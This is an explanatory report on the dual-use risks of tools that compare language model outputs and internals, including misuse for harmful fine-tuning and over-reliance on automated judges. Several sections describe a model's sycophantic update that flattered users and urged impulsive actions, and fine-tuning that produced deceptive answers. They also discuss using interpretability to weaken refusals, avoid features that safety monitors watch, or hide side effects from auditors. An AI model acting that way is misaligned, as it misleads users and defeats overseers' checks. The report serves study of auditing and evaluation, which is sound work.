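# Ethical Risks of Making Language Model Behaviour More Transparent: Misuse of Knowledge About Model Changes and Over-Reliance on Automated Evaluation

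## Background: two objections to tools that explain model behaviour

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to a prompt. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. An LLM's behaviour can change when someone rewords the prompt, trains the model further or swaps in a new version, and a person who reads only a few replies will often miss the change. Researchers have therefore built tools to reveal these changes. Some compare two large sets of outputs and list the differences, while others compare the numbers inside two models.

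Tools that explain model behaviour face two ethical objections. The misuse objection is that someone with bad intentions and some skill can use knowledge of how a change alters a model's behaviour to make a model harmful. The over-reliance objection is that busy, well-meaning people will come to trust an automatic tool and stop reading the outputs themselves, so they will miss harmful ones.

### How a model produces text

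The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to write. It contains the user's question and usually a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the company running the service places before the conversation. Small details of a prompt can greatly affect the model's answers. Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What's the Difference?*, put 500 opinion questions to an LLM in versions that differed only in layout. About half of the answers agreed with the opinion when the prompt had a line break between its parts or some added spaces, but 92% disagreed when a double bar separated the parts.

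The model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The software then turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random according to them. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the usual formula for the probability of token i:

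P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a 73% chance of being drawn at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2. Because each token becomes part of the input for the next step, one different draw early on can change all the text that follows.

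*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes that, in theory, a model at temperature zero always picks the likeliest token and so produces the same text every time. In practice, the text often varies. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring the cultural values of LLMs, reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, made 1,000 identical runs at temperature zero on a large open-weight model (one whose learned numbers, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter) and got 80 different texts. This happens because a provider's servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the other requests slightly change the token scores.

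A single changed reply is weak evidence that a model has changed. Finding out whether two prompts or two model versions produce different behaviour requires collecting many outputs from each and testing whether some feature appears more often in one set than chance would explain.

### Changes that nobody announces

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them with several reward signals (whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it), and the training adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated responses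 more likely. Work of this kind, done after a model's initial training, is called post-training, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) it accounts for a growing part of the improvement in AI systems. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to it in about a year.

The same technique works with bad examples. Harmful tuning means deliberately fine-tuning or otherwise altering a model to serve harmful ends.

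Providers do not always tell users about changes. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see but that the provider does not disclose. The change may be to the weights, the system prompt, the filters around the model, or the routing that decides which model answers which request. A model can also change while its name stays the same. Over nineteen months, the name "deepseek-chat" pointed to ten successive releases. DeepSeek listed these in its release notes, so they were not silent in the strict sense, but a developer could not have detected them from the name alone. Of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall scored, eight keep public release notes, mostly about launches and prices. Fewer than half document changes in the behaviour of existing versions, and two flag changes that affect safety. One rater assigned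 the scores, and a second person audited the evidence. Because the evidence came from public documents, the scores do not cover what providers do internally.

Chauvin and colleagues looked for model changes by sending a one-letter prompt every hour to 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as one provider serves it) for more than four months and tracking the probabilities of the first token in the reply. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, where users might expect the most stability. The changes are only suspected because the method cannot distinguish new weights from new server software, and of the four providers they asked, two did not answer and two declined to give details.

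Two episodes show how such changes can look to users. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made its replies markedly sycophantic, including by fuelling users' anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI had expected a subtle change and did not proactively announce it. It began to withdraw the update three days after finishing the rollout. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, that limited the length of replies, without changing the model's weights. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one measure, and Anthropic removed the instruction after four days. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes that spring's complaints to this change and two others, and notes that the complaints were at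 first hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

### Outputs, internals and evaluators

Tools can make a model's behaviour more transparent by comparing outputs or by examining internal computations, and the two objections do not apply equally to both approaches. An output comparison tool finds systematic differences between two sets of outputs, from two prompts or two models. Anyone who can send prompts to a model can use one. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations that produce a model's behaviour, requires access to the weights or to the values the model computes as it runs. Model diffing, the search for differences between two models, can use either approach. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares internal model diffing to version control in software, where a programmer reviews the changed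 lines instead of rereading the whole program.

Internal methods can also provide a way to control the behaviour. In one open-weight model, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature (a recurring pattern in the internal values) that governed refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, and they could switch the refusals on and off by turning that feature up or down. An output comparison only describes what changed and provides no way to control it. The misuse objection therefore seems stronger against internal methods, though only people who have the model's weights can act on what those methods find.

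Methods that describe a model's outputs can also miss what the model has learned. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested two such methods on a model fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that its user was a woman. Neither method found the assumption, because it never appeared in the texts they collected.

The over-reliance objection depends on the distinction between automatic and human evaluation. An automatic evaluator is any program that scores or flags model outputs without a person reading them. The simplest ones count correct answers or measure how many words an output shares with a reference text. An LLM judge is an automatic evaluator that is itself a language model, and it can apply a looser instruction, such as "flag any reply that gives dangerous advice". Simple scores are fast and cheap, but they measure only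 what someone chose in advance. LLM judges are more flexible, but Hedderich and colleagues cite work finding that they are biased and unstable and often disagree with human judgment. Human readers can notice things nobody thought to look for, but they are slow and inconsistent, and sometimes see patterns in data where there are none.

The sycophantic GPT-4o update went through both automated and human evaluation before its release. OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on deployment tracked sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, while users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI gave the testers' concerns less weight than the favourable metrics and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. Automated evaluation was not solely responsible, since the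 users' approval also weighed heavily in the decision.

### The 2025 ethics statement

Hedderich and colleagues, most of them at LMU Munich, built Spotlight, a tool that compares two sets of model outputs and lists the words that occur systematically more often in one than in the other. A person then interprets the list. The researchers discuss both objections in four sentences of an appendix on ethics.

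They grant that understanding prompt and model changes better and more easily could help someone modify LLMs for "nefarious goals", but they think the benefits, including more transparency and better ways to identify problematic biases in LLM outputs, outweigh this risk. They also grant that users who rely too heavily on automated evaluation could miss problematic outputs, but respond that the risks of their approach are "not higher than with existing automatic evaluation methods".

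The paper contains evidence for one of the benefits. When the researchers asked a model for a story about a doctor, 73% of the doctors were women. When they named the doctor Smith, 99% were men, and Spotlight picked up the shift through the word "he". Someone checking a product for gender bias would want to know that. But the claim that benefits outweigh risks also needs an estimate of the risk, and the paper offers none. Its experiments measured whether methods could recover differences that the researchers had planted in texts, and whether a correct hint helped people to spot a difference. Nobody in these experiments tried to tune a model for harm or worked from a list that omitted a harmful difference. Both replies may well be right, but the paper asserts them without testing them, and four sentences in an appendix leave little room for more.

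The reply on over-reliance has a further weakness because it compares the new tool with existing automatic methods. If those methods miss a lot, the tool can be no worse than they are and still leave people badly exposed. The comparison also assumes that the tool replaces another automatic method. In their favour, Hedderich and colleagues present Spotlight as a complement to existing techniques, including full manual evaluation, and its design keeps a person in the process. But a team short of time might use the list of words where it would once have read the texts, and the tool should then be compared with a human reader.

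### What the statement leaves open

Whether the misuse objection succeeds depends first on marginal uplift, which is how much a tool adds to what a person who wants to make a model harmful could already do without it. Someone with an open-weight model and a file of harmful examples can start fine-tuning without comparing outputs. If that is enough for their purpose, a comparison tool adds little. But a tool that reveals side effects could add much more if the hard part is making a model harmful in one respect while everything else about it looks normal.

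Defenders, who may be developers, outside auditors or customers worried about the latest version, can also gain from these tools. The tools are dual use, meaning the same knowledge can serve protective and harmful purposes, though not necessarily equally well. A defender gains almost no safety from learning only that a new version uses more tables, but a lot from learning that it has begun to give dangerous advice that every standard test missed.

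Automatic evaluators are usually checked for missed harm by measuring recall, the share of problematic outputs that they flag. At a recall of 90%, an evaluator misses one harmful output in ten, and its results don't show that anything was missed.

If people keep reading samples themselves, they may catch problems that an automated evaluator misses, but if they stop, those problems go undetected. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated aid's verdict or overlook problems it doesn't flag, can lead people to stop checking.

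The answers also affect who should have the tools. If a few companies kept the tools private, people tuning models for harmful purposes couldn't use them, but neither could outsiders who might have found problems that the companies' own evaluators missed.

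## How tools for comparing model outputs work

A comparison tool can help a defender or an attacker only with the differences it can find. Spotlight is a good first example because its steps are simple.

### Spotlight, step by step

The user generates many texts from each of two prompts, or from each of two models given the same prompt. Hedderich and colleagues generated 500 texts per group in their demonstrations. The software splits every text into tokens, which here are roughly words and punctuation marks, and ignores their order and how often each one appears.

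A token pattern is a set of tokens, and it occurs in a text if all its tokens do. In symbols, a pattern p occurs in a text g if

p ⊆ set(g)

where set(g) is the set of different tokens in g. The pattern {Dear, Professor} occurs in any email that contains both words, even if they are three sentences apart. Capital letters count, so "She" and "she" are two tokens.

The software then looks for patterns that occur in systematically more texts from one group than from the other. A collection of texts with 5,000 different tokens has about 12.5 million possible pairs and 21 billion possible triples, and many of them will differ between the groups by chance. Spotlight therefore uses a method called Premise, which treats the search as a compression problem. Each pattern added to the list lengthens the description of the two groups, but if the pattern is much more common in one group, it also shortens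 the rest of the description. Premise keeps a pattern only if it makes the description shorter overall. This test excludes most chance differences, as well as patterns that repeat what another pattern already captures. The search takes seconds or minutes on a laptop.

The last step falls to a person, who reads the texts behind each pattern and works out what it means. In one demonstration, Hedderich and colleagues asked Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, two generations of Meta's open-weight model, for 500 short stories each about a day in the life of a Dr. Li. The pattern {She, she} occurred in 240 of the Llama 2 stories and 389 of the Llama 3.1 stories, while {He, he, his} fell from 282 to 103. This suggests that more of the doctors had become women, but "she" could also be a patient or a nurse. A closer look at the stories settled the question. The doctor was a woman in 220 of the 500 stories by Llama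 2 (44%) and in 393 of those by Llama 3.1 (79%). (The paper's running text gives 56% for Llama 2, which is the share of men in its own table.)

In the same comparison, {care} fell from 337 stories to 53, and {clinic} fell from 327 to 70. Both counts changed more than the count for {She, she}. Someone has to decide that the doctors' gender deserves attention and that their place of work probably doesn't.

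The result also depends heavily on the prompt. After the same upgrade, the number of stories in which the doctor was a woman rose from 360 to 422 when the prompt left the doctor unnamed, and from 1 to 156 when it named a Dr. Smith. A user who tested only the unnamed doctor would have measured a shift of 12 percentage points, compared with 35 for Dr. Li.

Some of the other discoveries were merely odd. When Hedderich and colleagues moved from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models, the number of Dr. Li stories with an oatmeal breakfast rose from 0 to 305 out of 500. Stories about a Kenyan farmer had used a wide range of names, but after the upgrade more than 60% of them featured a man called Juma. The tool also found something more useful, a fault in the opinion questions. The researchers had told a model to answer as an agreeable person, and the pattern {You, you, believe} revealed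 that 41 of its 500 answers told readers what they themselves believed. Someone reading ten of the 500 answers at random would have had a 43% chance of seeing no example, so the tool is clearly better than a quick look here.

### What Spotlight misses

In real use, nobody knows every difference between two groups of texts, so nobody can tell how many a tool has missed. Hedderich and colleagues built three benchmarks to avoid this problem. For each one, they generated texts from a single source, split them into two groups and changed certain words by rule, so any systematic difference between the groups was one they had introduced. They tried several ways of finding these differences, including Premise, plain word counting and giving LLMs both groups of texts and asking them to name the differences.

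The first benchmark tested for a skew in gender. The researchers took stories about male doctors and switched the pronouns in some of them, so that half the doctors in one group were men and between 60% and 90% in the other. A method passed if it listed any gendered pronoun. The results for a skew of 80% against 50% depended on how many texts each group held:

| Method | 10 texts | 50 texts | 100 texts | 150 texts | 200 texts |
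|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise | missed | found | found | found | found |
| Word counting (c-tf-idf) | found | found | found | found | found |
| GPT-4o, full texts | found | could not run | could not run | could not run | could not run |
| GPT-4o, first two sentences only | found | found | found | missed | missed |
| Llama 3.1 70B, full texts | found | missed | could not run | could not run | could not run |

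The LLMs failed on larger groups partly for practical reasons. Llama 3.1 70B ran out of memory on the researchers' hardware, and GPT-4o hit a limit on tokens per minute. Newer models and bigger budgets may remove these obstacles. But GPT-4o also missed the skew in 150 shortened texts after finding it in 100, even though the 150 texts fit within its input limit.

With 100 texts per group, Premise found skews of 70% and above but missed 60% against 50%, partly because it is cautious. If both groups had the same share of men, a gap of ten or more stories in a hundred would still appear by chance roughly one time in six, so a method that reported every such gap would raise many false alarms. With 500 texts per group, a gap of ten percentage points would be very unlikely to arise by chance, though the researchers did not report that test. Word counting caught the 60% skew, but it had an advantage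 because the researchers set the length of its list to the true number of planted differences. A list of fixed length always contains entries, even when the groups do not differ.

A tool that stays silent about a shift from 50% to 60% has not shown that the two versions treat men and women alike.

The second benchmark used emails from students to professors. A set of rules made half of them less formal, for example by replacing "Dear Professor" with "Hey" or "Yo", and some of the phrases involved were up to ten tokens long. The researchers scored each method with F1, which combines precision (the share of reported patterns that are right) with recall (here, the share of planted patterns that the method finds):

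F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of planted patterns found, FP is the number of reported patterns that were not planted, and FN is the number of planted patterns missed. If there are twenty planted patterns and a method reports ten patterns, eight of them correct, it scores 16 / (16 + 2 + 12) = 0.53. Premise scored 0.37, and the other methods that could handle the task scored 0.

The 0.37 figure understates Premise's performance because only exact matches counted. Premise reported {hope, email, finds, well}, which lacks the "I" and "you" of the planted phrase but is still recognisable as the stock opening of an email. When the researchers accepted every pattern that shared a word with a planted one, precision rose to 0.9 and recall to 0.7. A user could therefore trust most of the patterns on the list, but about three in ten of the planted changes were missing from it, even by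 this looser standard.

The third benchmark tested how a word's rarity affects detection. It used two groups of 5,000 film reviews, and the researchers replaced the positive adjectives in one group with their opposites. Nearly every method handled common adjectives easily. Recall fell as the words became rarer, and PySubgroup was the only rival of Premise that still did well on words of medium frequency. Hedderich and colleagues kept Premise anyway, because it can find patterns of several words and rarely reports false ones.

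Premise can sometimes find rare patterns if they are confined to one group. In the farming stories, it found {drought, Undeterred, dug}, which occurred in 15 of the 500 stories set in Kenya and in none of those set in Kansas. But it only detects patterns that use the same words each time. Dangerous advice that was worded differently in every reply could be more frequent than this and still produce no pattern.

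The differences planted in all three benchmarks were word swaps, which suit a tool that looks for words. Hedderich and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test changes in general topic, information density or the order of events, and that their methods might struggle with these. For example, a story in which the doctor lies to the patient can contain exactly the same tokens, in a different order, as one in which the patient lies to the doctor.

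### When a language model describes the differences

An LLM can describe a change that has no fixed vocabulary, such as a colder tone or weaker reasoning, but it can also describe changes that aren't there. Tools that use an LLM to compare outputs therefore have one stage that proposes differences and another that checks them.

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) describes an early tool for comparing model outputs. A "vibe" is an axis along which two texts can differ, such as formal to friendly. The tool shows GPT-4o a few prompts at a time, each with both models' replies, and asks for axes that distinguish the models. It merges the suggestions and keeps the most common ones. Two LLM judges then score each pair in a fresh set of replies on each axis: 1 if model A is higher, −1 if model B is higher and 0 for a tie. Because LLM judges tend to favour a reply based on its position,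 each judge scores every pair twice, with the order swapped. If the verdict changes with the order, that judge's score becomes 0.

The tool then drops any axis on which the judges agree too little or which separates the models too weakly. It measures separation by the average score over all prompts. If model A is friendlier on 50 prompts out of 100, model B on 20, and 30 are ties, the average is (50 − 20) / 100 = 0.3. The tool then collects the pairs of replies that it still cannot match to the right model using the remaining axes, asks GPT-4o for new axes that would separate them, and repeats the process, usually for three rounds.

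Dunlap and colleagues applied this to conversations in which users had compared Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus. Llama was friendlier and funnier, used more bold and italic type, and commented less on ethics. Using ten such axes, a simple statistical model correctly matched replies to the models that wrote them about 80% of the time. A company choosing a model might well care about how often it comments on ethics, which a score for correct answers would not measure.

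VibeCheck can miss rare behaviour because it drops any axis with an average score below 0.05. Suppose one model gives dangerous advice in 3% of its replies, the other never does, and the judges score everything else as a tie. The average is 0.03, so VibeCheck drops the axis, even though it may be the most important difference between the two models.

Kempf and colleagues describe a way to keep such cases visible. They split the average into two numbers. Frequency, f, is the share of prompts on which the judge sees the behaviour at all, and accuracy, a, is the share of those on which the expected model shows it more strongly. The average score is then

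f × (2a − 1)

A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always in the same model scores 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, the same as a behaviour that appears on every prompt but points to the right model only 55% of the time (1 × 0.1). Reporting f and a separately lets a user search for rare but consistent behaviours, which someone worried about harm would want to find.

Their own pipeline also uses more replies. It runs both models on 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, and an LLM lists the differences between each pair of replies. The software replaces the models' names with a neutral placeholder and clusters similar statements, so "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" end up together. An LLM then sums up each cluster in one sentence. The software discards a cluster if neither model accounts for at least 65% of its statements. A judge checks the remaining sentences without knowing which model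 each is supposed to describe, then checks them again on 500 new prompts. Clustering brings back a milder form of the problem with rare behaviour, because an observation that the LLM makes only once or twice is unlikely to form a cluster.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), whose main concern in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* is statistical discipline, criticise VibeCheck for lacking rigorous statistical validation. Their criticism is reasonable, because an average score of 0.05 on 100 prompts means that one model came out ahead only five more times than the other, which could easily be luck.

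The pipeline built by Pope and colleagues groups prompts by topic. For each topic, an LLM sees about 20 pairs of replies and writes one hypothesis about how the models differ. A second LLM then sees the hypothesis and a reply to a prompt the first LLM never saw, without being told which model wrote the reply. It scores from 0 to 100 how well the reply fits the description of one model or the other. If the hypothesis is right, the two models' scores should differ, and a standard statistical test checks whether they do. Because about seven of 135 false hypotheses would pass an ordinary 5% test by luck, the pipeline also applies a correction that aims to keep false findings to about 5% of those reported.

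The test of the pipeline compared a copy of a Gemini model instructed to adopt a persona with an unchanged copy. It covered 36 personas, with four runs each. In every run, at least one hypothesis named the persona, and on average 65% of the topics produced such a hypothesis. This is a good result, but a persona affects nearly everything a model writes, so it is about the easiest kind of change to notice. A behaviour that appears in one reply in a hundred would be absent from a sample of 20 replies about 82% of the time. Even when it did appear, the single hypothesis for that topic might describe a more common difference instead.

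More statistical analysis cannot correct for a weakness in the LLM that describes the differences. Dunlap and colleagues compared VibeCheck's results with those of an older study, in which 200 people read answers by GPT-3.5 and by humans and noted how they differed. VibeCheck found most of the same characteristics but missed the readers' observation that GPT may fabricate facts. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o, which proposed the axes, has the same weakness. An LLM that cannot tell false statements from true ones will not list false statements as a difference, however many replies it receives.

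The judges also make mistakes. Dunlap and colleagues write that the cheap models they used as judges were often wrong, and that running VibeCheck again can produce different axes. Kempf and colleagues used a judge to check whether certain replies assumed that the user was a woman. Two of the replies were travel guides that advised modest dress "especially for women", but the judge marked only one as making that assumption.

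A person using these tools still has to choose prompts likely to bring out the behaviour that matters, and to check any important claim against the replies. This check takes more effort than with Spotlight, because a claim such as "model A is more cautious" has to be tested by reading, while a token pattern can be traced directly to the texts that contain it.

### Comparing texts through a reader model

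Another design compares texts using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that breaks a model's internal values into many separate features that people can try to label. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) feed both models' replies to a third model, the reader, and record which of the reader's features each reply activates. The SAE is applied only to the reader, so the method works even when the weights of the models being compared are private.

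For each token the reader computes a list of numbers, x. The SAE turns x into a much longer list, a, and then tries to rebuild x from it:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Here σ is a simple function applied to each number. Training adjusts the weights W and b so that the rebuilt x̂ comes close to x, and a penalty pushes most of the entries in a to zero. Because only a few entries are active at a time, each tends to stand for something a person can recognise, such as mentions of dogs. To label an entry, an LLM reads ten phrases that activate it and ten that do not, then writes what the first ten have in common.

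To compare two models, the software records which features activate anywhere in each reply, calculates the share of each model's replies that activate each feature, and subtracts one share from the other. If a feature appears in 60% of one model's replies and 35% of the other's, the difference is 25 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues take the 200 features with the largest differences, write better labels for them, and have an LLM condense these into at most ten hypotheses. An LLM judge then checks each hypothesis against the replies.

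With this method they found that Grok-4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, points out ambiguities in a question more often than nine other leading models. They also compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, and found that each generation mentioned trade-offs more often than the last. Producing hypotheses with LLMs alone cost two to eight times as much, partly because an LLM must reread the replies for every new comparison, while the reader's features can be reused.

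Features can also capture patterns in a text, such as repetition, that are separate from its topic. When Jiang and colleagues searched for replies in which a model was stuck in a loop, ordinary search software returned a text that discussed loops, while the SAE found one that kept repeating the French for "of fear and". In the data used to fine-tune an open model called Tulu 3, features also revealed a link between certain mathematics prompts and the phrase "I hope it is correct". An LLM that looked for such links in the same data missed this one. When Jiang and colleagues tested the finished model, it had picked up the phrase and used it even in some answers about programming.

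The hypotheses can be hard to interpret because features often describe the surface of a text. Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of a Gemini model, one of which used far more tables. Their LLM-based pipeline reported that this version "uses tables", while their SAE-based pipeline reported more pipe and hyphen characters, leaving a person to infer that these characters drew tables in plain text. Context can also be lost if the reader is given only the replies, as in Jiang and colleagues' work. Kempf and colleagues included the prompts too because, as they point out, the meaning of "Yes, you should do it" depends on whether the question was about helping a friend or hurting one.

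A more basic limit is that the tool can report only what the SAE has a feature for. Jiang and colleagues used a public SAE with 65,536 features from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, but found labels for only 61,521. They suggest that the gap may exist because Goodfire removed "a significant portion of harmful features". Removing such features makes it harder for people to steer an open-weight model towards harm by amplifying them. But it also prevents an auditor from using them to detect harmful changes, and the tool's report does not show that they are missing.

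### Side-by-side viewers

Some tools mainly make the replies easier to read and leave most of the analysis to the user. *LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Wexler and colleagues, 2024) describes a viewer that more than 400 people at Google used within three months of its announcement. It shows each prompt in a table with the replies of two models, a score from an LLM judge and a summary of the judge's reasons. Charts beside the table show which kinds of prompt each model did better on, which reasons came up most often, and which phrases one model used far more than the other. Users can also write their own searches, such as one for "I'm sorry", which often marks a refusal.

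This design makes it easy to move from a statistic to the replies behind it, but users can skip that step, and those who look only at the charts are relying on the judge. Users who run their own searches will also find only what they thought to look for. In a study with six Google employees, one participant read the lowest-scoring replies one by one because the judge is not always right. Another hid the scores and tried to guess them.

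*LLMbench* (Berry, 2026) presents a viewer for scholars who want to read model replies closely. The viewer places two replies side by side, marks the words that differ, and colours each token by how likely the model was to choose it. In one reply about the writer Italo Calvino, the model had given the 26th token a probability of only 12%, so the sentence could easily have gone another way. This helps a reader see that a striking phrase may have been a chance draw. But only some providers release these probabilities, and the probabilities do not show whether a sentence is true or safe. The reader must also do all the interpretation, which is possible for a few replies but not for the thousands that might be needed to find a rare fault.

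## Does understanding model changes help the wrong people? The two views

A comparison tool produces the same list of differences for everyone who runs it. An auditor can use the list to find a harmful change, and the person who made the change can use it to see what an auditor would find. Some people conclude that spreading knowledge about model changes is dangerous. Others accept that some people will abuse this knowledge but think everyone else gains more.

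### The argument that such knowledge is dangerous

The argument has four premises:

1. Tuning is trial and error, because nobody can predict exactly what a set of training examples will do to a model.
2. A tool that shows what changed shortens each trial.
3. The tool also shows side effects that would give a harmful change away, so the tuner can remove them before anyone else sees the model.
4. The software works equally well for every user, whatever that user wants.

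If all four are true, better tools make harmful tuning both cheaper and harder to detect.

There is good evidence that tuning has unpredictable results, so someone who tunes a model for harm faces the same surprises as everyone else. *Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects several examples. Training a model to forget dangerous biology can also make it worse at chemistry. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a harmless set of everyday instructions and answers, weakened safety behaviour by as much as 25% in earlier work. Other researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it also gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming. Kassem and colleagues tested a smaller version of that model and saw such answers to about 4.7% of test prompts.

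A small experiment by Hedderich and colleagues suggests that a tool can shorten the checking. They showed people two groups of ten short texts about a harvest, which differed systematically only in the crops they named. Without help, 25% of the participants found the difference, and 54% reported differences that were only chance variation. When the words "maize, beans" appeared above the texts, more people found the difference, and the average time fell from 301 to 207 seconds. Since 87% of the participants had never programmed, the hint reached people without technical skill, and it would presumably have worked just as well for someone with bad intentions. But the hint was always correct, and the task was much easier than checking a real model.

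Kassem and colleagues built MNEME to help auditors find the side effects of fine-tuning. The tool runs an original model and its fine-tuned copy on the same ordinary text and breaks the internal values of both into a shared set of features. It then measures which features the fine-tuning strengthened or weakened, and an LLM describes them in words. A tuner who fears discovery could use the same descriptions as a list of side effects to fix.

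Even harmless side effects could make users suspicious. When Hedderich and colleagues moved from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o-mini, the share of their Dr. Li stories that contained both "positive" and "impact" fell from 78% to zero. If a tampered copy of a familiar model showed a change that large, regular users might well notice. A tuner who learned of the change first could try to reverse it.

Contributors to online forums on AI safety have also raised the possibility that the wrong people are the model's owners. A company or government that understands its model well enough to steer it could make the model leave out neutral points of view, or use it to mass-produce fake news with a consistent political line. These owners might be the "defenders" in an argument about outside attackers, so whether better control is beneficial depends on their aims too.

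### How risk catalogues and surveys describe the danger

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) catalogues risks for people who write safety standards, particularly under the EU's AI Act. Its four-sentence entry on "Misuse of interpretability techniques" gives two examples. In one, someone uses mechanistic interpretability to find and weaken the neurons behind a safety behaviour, or to censor certain information. In the other, an attacker uses knowledge of a model's internal workings to design inputs that make it misbehave.

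The entry is weaker evidence than it may seem. Gipiškis and colleagues define a risk source as something with the potential to give rise to risk, and they do not claim that all the risks they list are equally likely or severe. They offer the list as a checklist to help safety engineers overlook less. Both examples cite the same earlier work, and neither describes an incident. The catalogue also lists the same kind of intervention, changing a model's internal representations, as an experimental safety measure, for instance to correct a false belief about health.

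Both examples also concern a model's internals, so the entry lends little support to the misuse objection against output comparison tools.

*Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey, discusses methods that track how a model's abilities change between initial training and fine-tuning. It points out that these methods also identify the parts of the model on which its abilities and safety depend. An attacker could then disrupt those parts.

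*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability and its uses in safety, gives the fullest account of how these techniques could be misused. It describes them as inherently dual-use. Methods for editing a model's knowledge can insert false facts as readily as they correct errors. Steering, which pushes a model's internal values in a chosen direction while it runs, can bring out harmful behaviour as easily as it suppresses it. A published account of how a model refuses dangerous requests could help people get round the refusal, and if the features that a safety monitor watches became public, attackers could try to avoid triggering them. Barez and colleagues mark this risk "current" in a table of how soon risks are likely to appear. But they illustrate it with scenarios and cite no recorded attack, so the rating is their judgement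 about what is possible now.

### What the toolmakers concede

Researchers who build or test such methods often mention misuse in a short statement on ethics or broader impacts, but they name quite different dangers.

Hedderich and colleagues worry about harmful modification, which is the concern closest to the argument above, and only they say outright that the benefits outweigh the risk. Kassem and colleagues worry about privacy and secrets, writing that someone could adapt any interpretability tool to "probe or extract sensitive information from models". They do not mention that someone tuning a model for harmful purposes might want to know about side effects, even though MNEME reports them.

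*LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's internal values to predict whether its answer to a factual question is correct, with about 75% accuracy. It warns that methods for exposing hidden mechanisms could in principle help someone weaken safety behaviour or bypass safeguards, even though this use seems harmless. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tests claims about what individual parts of a model do. It names dual use as the work's main negative impact, because more precise methods could help people target a model's weaknesses or manipulate its behaviour.

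Quirke is also the only one who describes limiting his own work for this reason. He reported aggregate results on simple tasks, such as arithmetic and dates, and did not release harmful prompts or a method for use on deployed models. Kassem and colleagues encourage responsible use, and Liu and colleagues urge care, but neither request will stop someone who intends harm. Liu and colleagues published their code, as did Hedderich and colleagues.

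The statement by Kassem and colleagues has another weakness. They write that they did not fine-tune models on harmful content and instead evaluated models that others had already released. But in the body of the paper they explain that some of the models they needed were not public, so they fine-tuned copies themselves. One copy reproduced an experiment that makes a model more willing to follow harmful instructions, though its training examples contained nothing explicitly toxic. They had a good reason, since a tool for detecting harmful changes has to be tried on changed models, but it means that defensive research can involve making the harmful changes it is meant to detect.

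None of the four statements includes an estimate of how likely misuse is or how much the method would help. The concessions are still some evidence of risk, because people who have built a tool have little reason to exaggerate its dangers. But a warning about "any interpretability tool" does not show that they found a specific danger in their own.

### A separate worry about faster AI progress

Some critics of interpretability fear that understanding models will help developers build more powerful ones before anyone knows how to make them safe. This concern differs from misuse because it doesn't require anyone to have bad intentions.

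*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) treats the risk of speeding up AI capabilities as separate from dual use. The review says interpretability research had little effect on capabilities for most of its history, but it notes recent exceptions. Researchers who studied induction heads, parts of a model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, went on to design new model architectures, and other analyses of model internals led to efficiency gains. The review also includes discoveries about scaling laws, which describe how performance grows with a model's size and training data. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the long study of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the tokens of a text to one another, with "numerous fundamental improvements".

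One of the new architectures, called H3, started an argument about whether to publish interpretability research. A commenter on *Interpretability externalities case study*, a forum post, recalls that people on Twitter saw H3 as a capability advance that had come out of interpretability. This was one reason for a second post, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*. One reply there argues that researchers in any field should hold back a result if they strongly suspect that it advances capabilities. The writer doubts that interpretability research is so likely to advance capabilities that it needs a special rule.

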